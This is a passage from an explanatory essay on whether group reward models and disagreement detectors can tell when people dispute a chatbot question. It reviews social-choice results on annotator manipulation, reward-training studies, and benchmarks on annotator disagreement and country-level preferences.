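| North and south | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The people and their preferences are the same in both rows. Pairing people who agree gives a between-group variance of 0.16, eight times the example threshold, while pairing people who disagree gives zero. A developer could therefore make a question look contested or uncontested by redrawing the groups, much as politicians can redraw voting districts.

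Using all four subgroups separately also gives 0.16. Splitting a group never lowers the true between-group variance if each part is weighted by its size, so finer groups are a partial safeguard. But each finer group has fewer choices to train on, which makes its model noisier. And the four subgroups reveal the split only because they already separate renters from homeowners.

The signal also violates anonymity, the requirement that the result stay the same if two people swap ballots. If northern homeowners and southern renters swapped their choices, the variance between north and south would rise from zero to 0.16, though the vote totals for A and B would not change. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether democratic norms such as anonymity should apply to AI feedback. Supporters of group models can reply that they want to know who disagrees, but they then have to defend their choice of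 groups.

Conitzer and colleagues distinguish groups that developers fix in advance, such as countries, from groups formed after collecting feedback. Polis forms its groups the second way, from people's votes. On the rent question, grouping people by their choices would reveal the split between renters and homeowners even if the developer didn't know who rents. It would also find some split in random noise, so the developer would need to check the groups against choices not used to form them.

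### Exaggerated dissent

If disagreement changes the chatbot's answer, people have a reason to exaggerate it. Suppose three-quarters of a city's people belong to one group and a quarter to another, and the chatbot gives the more popular answer unless the between-group variance exceeds 0.02. In the larger group, 70 per cent prefer A. Members of the smaller group all lean mildly towards B, so over many similar comparisons they would honestly choose A 45 per cent of the time. The variance is 0.016, so the chatbot gives answer A.

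The smaller group's members then start choosing B almost every time, and their model's probability for A falls to 0.05. A would still win an open vote with 54 per cent, but the variance between the group models is now 0.106, so the chatbot gives a balanced answer.

The larger group can manipulate the signal too. Suppose 80 per cent of its members prefer A and the smaller group answers honestly. The variance is 0.031, and the chatbot gives a balanced answer. If one in eight of A's supporters in the larger group chose B instead, the group's share for A would fall to 70 per cent and the variance to 0.016. The chatbot would then give answer A, which the people who switched prefer to a balanced answer.

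Under any voting rule that involves no chance, is not a dictatorship and can produce at least three outcomes, someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published this theorem in the 1970s, and An and Du (2026) state it in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*. The theorem assumes that people may rank the outcomes in any order. A chatbot that can answer A, answer B or give a balanced answer has three possible outcomes. An and Du point out that training the rule with machine learning does not avoid the theorem, although developers can measure how often manipulation succeeds and train the rule to resist it.

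In some settings, taking the median rating protects against exaggeration. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three people rate an answer from 0 to 10. Two give it 6, and the third person's honest rating is 3. If the third person reports 0 instead, the mean falls from 5 to 4, which is closer to their honest rating. The median stays at 6, so they gain nothing by exaggerating. But a disagreement signal measures spread, and the same exaggeration raises the variance of the three ratings from 2 to 8. A rule that protects the choice of answer from exaggeration may therefore not protect the disagreement signal.

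### The cost of honest feedback

A training method is strategyproof if each annotator does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies whether reward training can have this property. In its model, each annotator's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's known features, and the aim is to maximize the annotators' average reward.

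Existing methods, including MaxMin-RLHF and a method that maximises a cautious estimate of the average reward, are provably not strategyproof, meaning that an annotator can gain by misreporting their preferences. In an example for the second method, one annotator cares only about the first feature of an answer and another only about the second. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, and answer B scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. If both annotators are honest, A wins with a total reward of 1 to 0.75. If the first annotator pretends to dislike the second feature as much as the other likes it, that feature cancels out of the total and B wins. The first annotator's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other's falls from 0.5 to 0.

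In the worst case, one dishonest annotator can make this method's result almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference on a feature nobody cares about.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k annotators, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible average reward. They use voting theory to show that such a method must either follow one annotator or always choose between the same two options, and either approach can be very bad for everyone else. More data doesn't help, because the loss comes from the method itself.

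Their alternative is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each annotator's feature weights, along with a range of uncertainty, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the chatbot behaviour with the best result under the most pessimistic weights in that range. If d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons from each annotator, then, leaving out constants and logarithms:

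Gain from lying: at most about c × √(d/n)

Loss of average reward: at most about √(d/k) + c′ × k × √(d/n)

The factors c and c′ measure how well each annotator's comparisons cover the chatbot's possible behaviours. With enough annotators and many more comparisons from each, both bounds shrink towards zero. But the method needs a lot of data. If the number of annotators quadruples, each must supply 16 times as many comparisons to keep the last term the same. The method also assumes that the chatbot can vary each feature independently, which may not hold for real answers. For example, an answer cannot easily become more detailed without becoming longer.

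*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable result for rules that settle each question separately and count only which answer each person prefers. Mild and strong preferences count equally under these rules, so people gain nothing by exaggerating. The rules are strategyproof as long as an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely.

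Standard reward training approaches a rule of this kind if annotators choose consistently and the training questions match the ones users ask. This qualifies the warning from Siththaranjan and colleagues that annotators have a reason to misreport. That warning concerns a chatbot that looks for the highest-scoring answer, whereas the result from Wojtowicz and colleagues concerns one that picks each of two answers about as often as the annotators did.

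When a chatbot answers each question as a randomly chosen person would, strong preferences again count no more than weak ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss of welfare has no limit in the worst case. That case resembles the college-aid example, where a small group cares intensely and a large majority mildly disagrees. The loss was limited on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, because preferences rarely had this structure.

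Their theorem does not cover a threshold on between-group variance. In the city example, some of A's supporters could get A by voting for B, so an extra vote for A can make A less likely. Counting only the direction of preferences would not stop the smaller group from getting the balanced answer either. All its members lean towards B, so an honest count would already put its share for A at zero, and they could get the balanced answer without exaggerating.

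Another approach is to pay people for honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that reward truthful opinions even when nobody can check them. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) describes a design that aims to give honest workers more long-term influence or payment than dishonest ones. Payment may work for crowd workers, but campaigners may care more about the chatbot's answer than about the money.

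### How supporters can reply

One reply is that Arrow's theorem rules out certain ways of producing a group ranking, but a detector only has to report that the groups differ. *Measuring and Controlling Divisiveness in Rank Aggregation* (Colley, Grandi and colleagues, 2023) uses people's rankings to identify divisive issues instead of a collective favourite. Siththaranjan and colleagues also recommend detection and propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer.

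This reply answers the objection that no fair rule exists for combining the groups' preferences. It does not answer the same objection about combining votes within each group, because the detector starts from scores that already reflect a Borda count. It also does not address scale, the choice of groups or misreporting. Colley and colleagues study how people could manipulate measures of divisiveness.

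A second reply is to use vote shares instead of scores. A developer would directly predict what share of each group prefers A to B, or use a set of reward functions calibrated to match such shares, as in pairwise calibration. This removes the scale problem, because doubling a group's scores doesn't change how many of its members prefer A. It also removes much of the Borda problem, since the share that prefers A to B stays at 60 per cent in the example with the copied answer, and the shares stay at two-thirds in the circular example.

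Shares still depend on how the developer draws the groups, and people can still misreport their preferences. Shares also don't record how strong those preferences are, so they don't help the low-income students. Richer questions could recover some of that information. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per person is not enough to distinguish indifference from a sharp split, but under certain conditions two are enough to work out which types of people make up the population. The time people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

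A third reply, from Conitzer and colleagues, is that developers should openly choose the rule for combining people's preferences. Reward training already combines them, so a developer who declines to choose a rule still uses one. They suggest having several people rank the answers to each prompt, then applying a stated rule to the rankings before training. Alternatively, a model could predict how a representative set of people would rate each answer, and the system could hold a simulated vote. Some voting rules pick several winners, which the chatbot could list as typical answers to the question, producing a balanced answer without a separate test for disagreement.

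For developers who choose openly, one of several alternatives to Borda is Nash learning from human feedback. The survey describes this method, which skips the single score and trains a chatbot to do as well as possible in comparisons against any rival. If majority preferences form a cycle, the chatbot's answers vary among the options in the cycle. Under the survey's assumptions, the method's worst-case loss of welfare is about as small as anonymous comparisons allow. But if 55 per cent of people prefer A to B, the chatbot will always answer A when free to optimise fully, so the method is better for choosing answers than for detecting disputes.

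Openness is the best answer to the regrouping objection, although it doesn't identify the right groups. If a developer publishes the groups before running the models, critics can propose others and see whether the result changes. Openness also lets people challenge the use of Borda count and the choice of scale. Its weakness is that it makes manipulation easier, because people who know the groups and the threshold can work out how much dissent they need to reach it. Conitzer and colleagues note that people may manipulate less if they don't know the rule, but they compare relying on that ignorance to relying on secrecy for computer security.

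A developer could avoid the threshold on the most disputed topics by asking people whether they want A, B or a balanced answer. If everyone would rather see the balanced answer than the one they oppose, the options can be ordered with the balanced answer between A and B. The developer could then use the median choice, and nobody could get a result they prefer by lying. The balanced answer would win unless more than half of the people chose A or more than half chose B. A minority could no longer force neutrality by exaggerating, but the developer would have to hold a vote on each topic.

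## Can models tell when people disagree?

A developer can hold a vote only on topics it already knows people dispute, so the proposal depends on software that can pick those topics out of ordinary questions.

Several research teams have built models that detect disagreement and checked them against records of people's judgments. Most do this directly, with one model that learns to predict from the text alone how much people will disagree. Using group reward models is indirect, because it involves predicting each group's preference and then comparing the predictions. Xu and Jurgens likewise distinguish models of each annotator's judgments from models that predict disagreement itself.

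### How to score a detector

The most useful score is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a detector scores a random disputed item higher than a random undisputed one, counting a tie as half. Suppose a detector gives three disputed questions scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two undisputed questions scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The disputed question scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tends to score undisputed items higher than disputed ones.

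AUROC doesn't depend on how common disputes are or where the developer sets the threshold, but it measures only ranking. A chatbot also needs a threshold. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* treats ranking and the threshold as separate tests, because a model can rank items well while underestimating how much people disagree. A fixed threshold would then flag too few questions.

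Some studies instead report F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that people dispute, and recall is the share of disputed items that the detector flags.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on how common disputes are. A detector that flags everything scores 0.50 if a third of the items are disputed and 0.67 if half are. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without the score of a trivial strategy on the same items.

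### A range of scores for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved that reward training follows the Borda count, also proposed a way to detect the "hidden context" that this training obscures. Hidden context is anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was. Their method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, and the range is meant to reflect this context.

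In one version, the model gives each answer a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ. If a person chose A over B, the training penalty is

−log Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here it gives the chance that a score drawn from A's range is higher than one drawn from B's.

Suppose A's mean is 1 point above B's. If both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that 76 per cent of people will choose A, and the penalty is 0.27 if someone chooses A and 1.43 if they choose B. If both are 3, the prediction falls to 59 per cent and the penalties are 0.52 and 0.90. When everyone chooses A, standard deviations of 1 give the lower penalty. When people split evenly, the average penalty is 0.85 with standard deviations of 1 and 0.71 with standard deviations of 3, so training favours larger standard deviations for answers that divide people.

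The model could also lower the penalty for an even split by moving the two means together. More generally, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* shows that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predictions unchanged, so choices between pairs can't determine the absolute width of the ranges. The paper proposes also asking whether each answer passes two fixed quality thresholds. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84 per cent of people put an answer above 0 and 50 per cent put it above 1, then its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation about 1. The experiments took these extra labels mainly from other reward models and language-model judges, so they don't show how well the method works with people's own ratings.

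To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues use a measure of explained variance:

r² = variance of μ / (variance of μ + average of σ²)

The variance of μ measures how much the mean scores differ between answers, and the average of σ² measures how widely scores spread around each mean. An r² of 0.53 means that, under the model, 47 per cent of the variation in scores comes from hidden context. Multiplying all the scores by the same number doesn't change r².

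They tested the measure on a public dataset from Anthropic. Annotators had chosen the more helpful and honest answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The categorical version in the table predicts probabilities for a set of evenly spaced scores instead of a mean and a standard deviation.

| Training data | r², mean and variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
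| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, mixed | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture without data on which instructions the annotators had followed. But an r² of 0.53 indicates mixed data in one version and a single objective in the other, so developers can compare r² only between models of the same type. The data also mixed two objectives that often conflict, rather than two populations. People in different countries follow no such instructions, and their preferences overlap much more. Finally, r² is a single figure for the whole dataset, so it does not show which questions are disputed.

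Some evidence that the ranges are informative for individual answers comes from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25 per cent of these prompts. The categorical model did so for 32 per cent when the researchers compared mean scores, but for 13 per cent when they compared the bottom end of each range (the 1st percentile). Accuracy on ordinary requests stayed the same. The improvement suggests that the model gave wider ranges to helpful but harmful answers, on which the two objectives conflict.

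The ranges are not meant to capture estimation uncertainty, so a developer would still need repeated training runs or an ensemble to measure that.

### What annotators disagree about

A harder test uses annotators who all followed the same instructions. For *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets previously released with only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, with four annotators for each pair, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, with three to five. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers, unless none of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39 per cent of pairs diverged in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2.

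The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs to find out why people had disagreed. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, often in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
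| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals because of limited abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

These percentages are rough. Three of the researchers sorted 50 pairs from each dataset to check the categories, and they agreed moderately, scoring just under 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

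Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement reflects real differences in what people want rather than noise. But few of these disagreements are about contested questions. In one pair, the user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers are 356 and 53 words long. Annotators who disagree about that pair are disagreeing about length, so a balanced account of gold and silver would not help them.

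Conflicts of value appear mostly among the refusals. For example, one user asks about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer lists some, and the other says there are none. HelpSteer2 has very few cases like this. A detector trained on either dataset will therefore mainly learn to detect disagreements over style.

### Ordinary reward models and distributional ones

Zhang and colleagues tested whether an ordinary reward model gives two answers similar scores when people disagree about which is better. Their model predicts ratings from 1 to 5. The average gap between the two answers' scores was 1.57 when the annotators agreed, 1.34 when annotators on both sides had strong preferences, and 0.86 when most of them called the pair a tie. The smaller gap for ties shows that the scores reflected indifference to some extent, but the gap for a sharp split was similar to the gap for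 a consensus.

One likely reason is that developers usually train on the majority's choice, so a 3–2 split looks the same as a unanimous vote. But training on every annotator's choice did not improve detection much. The table shows AUROC for distinguishing sharply diverging pairs from pairs on which annotators agreed. For the ordinary models, a smaller gap counts as a sign of disagreement.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
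|---|---|---|
| Nemotron (large public model) | 0.400 | – |
| Skywork (large public model) | 0.494 | – |
| Bradley-Terry, majority choices | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all choices | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, original method | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, revised method | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Five rating levels | – | 0.648 |

Every ordinary model did slightly worse than guessing. Nemotron scored 0.400 because it tended to give larger score gaps to pairs that divided people. A developer who noticed this could reverse the ranking and get 0.600, about as good as the distributional models. Perhaps when two answers differ conspicuously, the model scores them far apart and people on each side feel strongly.

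The original distributional method uses the loss from Siththaranjan and colleagues. It detected some disagreement but predicted only 53 to 57 per cent of people's choices, compared with 64 to 68 per cent for the ordinary models. The revised method also learns whether each preference was strong, slight or absent, and accounts for the fact that a person who likes one of two similar answers will probably like the other. It predicted choices as well as the best ordinary models. It subtracts a multiple of the two standard deviations from the gap between the means, and a low result suggests a dispute.

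The best detector predicts how many annotators will give an answer each rating from 1 to 5. It multiplies the predicted chance of a 1 by the predicted chance of a 5, so the score is high only if some people would hate the answer and others would love it. Its AUROC is 0.648, which means it ranks a random diverging pair above a random agreed pair about 65% of the time.

Each test set had 500 pairs. If sharp splits were as common in the test sets as in the full datasets, only 55 to 75 pairs in each set had one, so differences of a few hundredths between methods could be due to chance. The gap between the revised method and the ordinary models on MultiPref is much larger than that.

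### The most and least divisive prompts

Zhang and colleagues then applied the five-level detector to WildBench, a test set of real requests to chatbots. They scored five leading chatbots' answers to each prompt, averaged the scores, and read the 50 prompts with the highest averages. For 21 of these prompts, some chatbots had complied while others refused, and 8 prompts were unclear. At least 21 of the 50 had neither feature. Because the researchers classified only these 50 prompts, the figures don't show how much more common such cases were among them than among lower-scoring prompts.

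The three highest-ranked prompts were a request to describe a person in a photograph, a request for a violent and sexualised story about two video-game characters, and an integral that the chatbot had to read from an image. People may well disagree about whether a chatbot should write the story. The integral has a correct value, and the difference was whether the chatbot could open the image.

One of the three lowest-ranked prompts asked how governments could encourage walkable cities that prioritize public transport over cars. This is very close to the question about car-free streets, and many drivers would object to the idea. But the user asked how to do it, not whether to, and the chatbots gave similar lists of strategies. The detector predicts disagreement about the quality of answers, so it missed a contested premise that every answer accepted. Group reward models would miss such premises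 for the same reason.

### Comparing models of individual annotators

*Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) is the test closest to the proposal's method, and it covers both direct detection of disagreement and comparison between models. Annotators had labelled short arguments on controversial topics with the values behind each argument. For the argument that a multi-party political system would bring new ideas to the forefront, one annotator chose concern for all people, and another chose achievement and personal security.

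The researchers took the four annotators with the most arguments in common and the eight most common values. They called an argument "subjective" for a given value if at least one of the four labelled it differently from the others. Each inferred method predicts all four annotators' labels and flags the argument as subjective if the predictions differ. The direct methods learn from arguments already marked as subjective or not.

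| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred, a separate model for each annotator | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Inferred, a shared model with four outputs | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Inferred, one model given the annotator's identity | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Direct, the same small language model (BERT) | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Direct, a larger language model (Llama) | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
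| Random guessing | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Two other direct methods, which also learned to place similar arguments close together, scored 0.65 and 0.71. Changing from BERT to Llama raised the F1 of direct detection by 0.10, but the F1 of the inferred method that was given the annotator's identity fell from 0.32 to 0.30.

The comparison that puts the inferred methods below random guessing may be unfair. On average, the precision of random guessing equals the share of items that are subjective, so about 53 per cent of the items used for the baseline must have been subjective. Homayounirad and colleagues balanced the data for the direct methods by paraphrasing examples of whichever class was rarer. They couldn't do this for the inferred methods, because each argument carries labels for several values. If the inferred methods were tested on a set in which only 30 per cent of items were subjective,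 random guessing would have scored about 0.38 on that set, roughly the same as the best inferred method.

Direct detection would probably still score higher. Taken at face value, the averages in the table imply that the Llama detector wrongly flags about 16 per cent of the items that aren't subjective. With the same error rates and only 30 per cent of items subjective, its F1 would fall from 0.80 to about 0.71. That is still almost double the best inferred result, though paraphrases of similar arguments in the training and test data could have made the direct task easier.

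The experiment differs from the proposal in other ways. Each model learned from one person, whereas a group reward model learns from many people, whose individual quirks partly average out. All four annotators had a Western background. They interpreted arguments rather than choosing between answers, so the models predicted yes-or-no labels instead of reward margins.

### How errors compound

The inferred methods' poor results are less surprising given how errors combine. Suppose four models each predict their own annotator's label correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. When all four annotators agree, the four predictions match only if every model is right or every model is wrong:

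0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴ = 0.41

The comparison would therefore flag 59 per cent of the arguments on which everyone agreed. Even if each model were right 90 per cent of the time, the comparison would flag 34 per cent of them. A direct detector makes only one prediction for each argument, so it does not accumulate errors across models.

Errors produce false alarms when models make them independently and hide real disputes when models share them. Most values don't apply to most arguments, so models that have learned little may all default to "no" and appear to agree. The low recall in the table suggests that this happened often. The separate models' F1 for predicting an annotator's own labels ranged from 0 to 0.71, depending on the annotator and the value. A model with an F1 of 0 never correctly identified the value, so it could not show where that annotator differed from the others.

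Comparing yes-or-no predictions also ignores how confident each model is. Probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 count as a disagreement, but 0.51 and 0.99 do not. The hate-speech study by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used the variance across 18 predicted labels instead, which may be why it had a better result. Comparison between annotators can therefore work, especially with many annotators and a graded measure.

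Zhang and Çöltekin provide more evidence that models can predict disagreement indirectly. They trained one set of models to predict the variance of people's ratings directly, and another to predict the full distribution of ratings, from which they calculated the variance. Both sets did about equally well, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.45 across three datasets of offensive, hateful and toxic language. Each model learned from everyone's ratings, so errors from separately trained models could not add up.

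Comparing the probabilities from two group reward models combines their errors. Suppose 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another prefer answer A, a gap of 15 percentage points, and each model's estimate is typically wrong by 10 points. If the errors are independent, the estimated gap is typically wrong by √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points, which is nearly as large as the true gap. If training instead pulls both models towards the pooled average, which is a risk when they share a starting model, the estimated gap shrinks and the dispute becomes harder to detect.

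### Sexism in three Arabic dialects

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, studied judgments of sexism, which depend heavily on people's values. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of the relevant dialect labelled each comment as sexist or not. The annotators disagreed on 34.1 per cent of the comments. Carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason, because every annotator got at least 95 per cent of the clear-cut test comments right.

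The researchers trained two Arabic language models in three ways. Some versions learned only the majority's label, some learned the share of annotators who called a comment sexist, and some had a separate output for each annotator. The researchers ranked comments by likely disagreement using s(1 − s), the formula for total disagreement from the car-free streets example. Here s is the predicted probability that a comment is sexist, averaged over the annotators' outputs in the versions that had them.

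The models' AUROC ranged from 0.580 to 0.672. A baseline that used only weighted word counts and learned only the majority's labels scored between 0.586 and 0.600. The best model beat the baseline by less than 0.09 on the same Saudi comments. Training on the share of votes instead of the majority's label improved AUROC in seven of eight comparisons, but never by more than 0.039.

The best score came from a model with a separate output for each annotator. This doesn't necessarily support the group proposal, because s(1 − s) includes the uncertainty in each output as well as the differences between outputs. When Bazaid and Zubiaga instead flagged comments on which the three yes-or-no predictions differed, F1 was between 0.34 and 0.42, which was lower on every test set than the F1 from flagging every comment. The outputs agreed too often, and they often differed on comments that had not divided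 the annotators.

Models trained on the annotators' individual labels or vote shares usually matched the distribution of votes better on average, even though they were poor at finding the disputed comments. A model can achieve this by making all its predictions less extreme, which moves it closer to the annotators where they split and further away where they agree. The models trained on vote shares usually showed this pattern. A developer who checks only the average match could mistake a model that is cautious about every comment for one that detects disagreement well.

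### Asking a language model

A cheaper option is to ask a general-purpose language model how people would judge a comment. Bazaid and Zubiaga told GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, that three Arabic speakers had judged each comment and asked how many had called it sexist. The model predicted the majority's label better than any of the trained models, but it was poor at identifying disputed comments, with an AUROC of 0.537 to 0.620, where 0.5 is chance.

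Its mistakes also show how a model's judgment can differ from a community's. In one group of 89 comments that it wrongly called sexist but the trained models classified correctly, 35 gave religious or modesty advice, such as telling women to wear the hijab. All three annotators agreed that 23 of those 35 were not sexist. So when the model disagrees with the annotators, that is not evidence that the annotators disagree with one another.

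In *Bridging the Gap*, Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025) asked four smaller open models to consider several groups' perspectives when judging hateful, offensive and abusive language. This was workable when the prompt contained no examples, but with examples the models often failed to reproduce the full range of human judgments.

Another approach is to reword the prompt and see whether the model changes its answer. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that most of the models it tested were less consistent on texts that human coders had disagreed about, but Mistral was more consistent on them. The paper also tested whether six features of a text predicted disagreement among the coders, and only length had a statistically significant association. If so few features of a text predict disagreement, a detector that uses only the text may never be very accurate.

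### Too few annotators per item

Low scores may also come from the test data. In the Arabic study, a comment counts as disputed if its three annotators disagree. If 80 per cent of speakers would call a comment sexist, it will still count as undisputed 52 per cent of the time, because three speakers chosen at random will all give the same answer that often.

This limits how well even a perfect detector could score. Suppose 30 per cent of comments divide people 70 to 30, and the rest divide them 95 to 5. With three annotators per comment, 63 per cent of the divisive comments and 14 per cent of the others would get split labels. A detector that knew exactly which comments were divisive would have an AUROC of only 0.75 against those labels. An AUROC of 0.67 looks better against a maximum of 0.75 than against 1, though the real maximum depends on how opinions are distributed, and three annotators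 per comment are too few to determine that.

MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and the value labels have the same weakness because they have only three to five annotators per item. In Zhang and Çöltekin's study, the correlations were highest for the hate-speech data, which had about 11 annotators per text, compared with 4 or 5 in the other two datasets. Better measurement may explain some of the difference in correlations, but the texts and rating scales also differed.

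### What a test of group models would need

In these results, direct detectors, which are trained on records of disagreement, usually do better than guessing. They also do better than ordinary reward models, which learn only which answer people prefer. Except on the value labels, where the data may have favoured them, they still make too many mistakes to be the only basis for deciding how a chatbot should respond.

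None of the four tests compared reward models trained on separate populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues mixed two objectives, *Diverging Preferences* pooled its annotators, and Homayounirad and colleagues modelled individuals. The Arabic study comes closest, but its annotators labelled only comments in their own dialect, so it shows disagreement only within each community. For example, three Egyptians may agree that advice to wear the hijab isn't sexist, while people elsewhere disagree. Bazaid and Zubiaga suggest collecting more labels to compare how the communities judge the same comments.

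Disagreement between individuals would also be an unfair test of group reward models, because much of it can be between members of the same group, and these models do not measure disagreement within groups.

In a fair test, many people in each group would judge the same pairs of answers. With 100 people per group, the measured gap between two groups has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, which is small enough to identify large differences. The two answers in each pair should take opposing positions and match in length and format. Researchers would train the group models on other questions, then compare their AUROC with that of a direct detector trained on the same people's choices. They should also include a word-count baseline and models trained on randomly shuffled groups.

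The test should also check whether the models correctly predict which group prefers which answer. With some training methods, the PRISM country models did worse than guessing on choices where a country's preferences differed from other countries'.

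## Are countries and demographic groups the right units?

A country's reward model can predict that country's distinctive choices poorly because it may have had too few examples of them to learn from, or because people in the country may share few preferences that set them apart. More data would help with the first problem, but the second would mean the developer has chosen the wrong groups.

### Seven countries and two starting models

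The country models from Oh and colleagues come closest to a direct test. Ordinary country training raised average accuracy by about 3.5 points, to 62.1 per cent, with the smaller starting model, but only from 62.6 to 62.9 per cent with a larger one, Tülu 3 8B. For Mexico, the gain was 9 points with the smaller model and less than 1 point with the larger.

The larger model without country training thus did slightly better than the smaller model with it. Much of the smaller model's gain may have been general skill at judging answers, which the larger model already had. The larger model may also have needed different training settings.

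The test sets were small. Oh and colleagues used countries with more than 20 participants in PRISM and held out about 15 per cent of each country's people for testing, so a country with 40 participants would have 6 people in its test set. They ran each setting three times but changed only the order of the training data, so their margins of error don't account for chance differences in who ended up in the test set.

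The global model is also a weak comparison because it was trained on other data. Training it on any country's PRISM choices could teach it what people like in short replies. The country label matters only if the Chilean model predicts Chileans better than a model trained on equally many people from elsewhere.

A second test used national opinion surveys. Oh and colleagues had the reward models score each survey option, then compared the scores with the shares of people in the country who had picked each one. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, models trained with their method averaged 89.7 for four countries, against 83.0 for the global model. Chile, Mexico and Canada gained about nine points each, and Australia lost slightly. This is better evidence that chatbot ratings carry information about a country's opinions. However, the method had already done best in these four countries, and a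 model can also raise its similarity by spreading its scores more evenly across the options.

### Treating large disagreement as noise

The method behind those survey results starts from the opposite assumption to the proposal. It gives each training choice a weight based on the global model's scores, r:

Weight = the smaller of 1 and e^((r(chosen) − r(rejected))/β)

The number β sets how sharply the weight falls. A choice gets full weight if the global model agrees with it. With β = 1, the weight falls to 0.61 if the global model scored the rejected answer half a point higher, and to 0.14 if it scored it 2 points higher. With a 2-point gap, a Chilean's choice of the answer against car-free streets would count for about a seventh as much as one the global model agreed with. Under the group proposal, such a large disagreement would instead be a warning that the question is contested.

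Oh and colleagues reason that a choice is more likely to be an error if it contradicts a strong consensus than if it contradicts a weak preference. Some of their most extreme cases support this, including a reply about slicing a cheesecake that ends in stray computer code.

But the rule also reduces the weight of choices that look sincere. One South African asked whether rich people control the government, and preferred a reply that called the topic complex over one that affirmed the influence of certain wealthy people. The rule gave that choice a weight of 0.25.

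In other cases, the global model was wrong. A Canadian asked whether they were too old to start learning Japanese. The global model scored a reply written as if by a 58-year-old learner much higher than one that addressed the question. The Canadian preferred the reply that addressed the question, as most people anywhere probably would. Disagreement with a global model therefore comes from a mix of local preferences, annotators' mistakes and the model's mistakes. Comparing country models with one another removes some of the disagreement caused by the model's mistakes, because every country's annotators can correct the same mistake.

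Milder disagreements did prove useful. Oh and colleagues dropped the pairs on which the global model already agreed confidently with the annotator and applied their weights to the remaining 58 per cent of the data. Average accuracy was 63.7 per cent, compared with 60.3 per cent for a random selection of the same size. The large disagreements may still not be noise, because a model can score well on all of a country's choices by getting the ordinary ones right, even if it misses the few on which the country differs sharply.

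### A whole survey against a single answer

Country labels look much more informative when researchers use many answers from each person. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used data from the Integrated Values Survey, which interviewed nationally representative samples in 92 countries. They took 100 people from each of India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, and trained a simple classifier to predict a person's country from all their answers. It was right 89.4 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

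They also had language models turn survey answers into preferences between chatbot replies. The classifier identified the country from these synthetic preferences 78.0 per cent of the time. The language models also received each person's demographic profile, so some of this signal may come from the models' own associations with such people.

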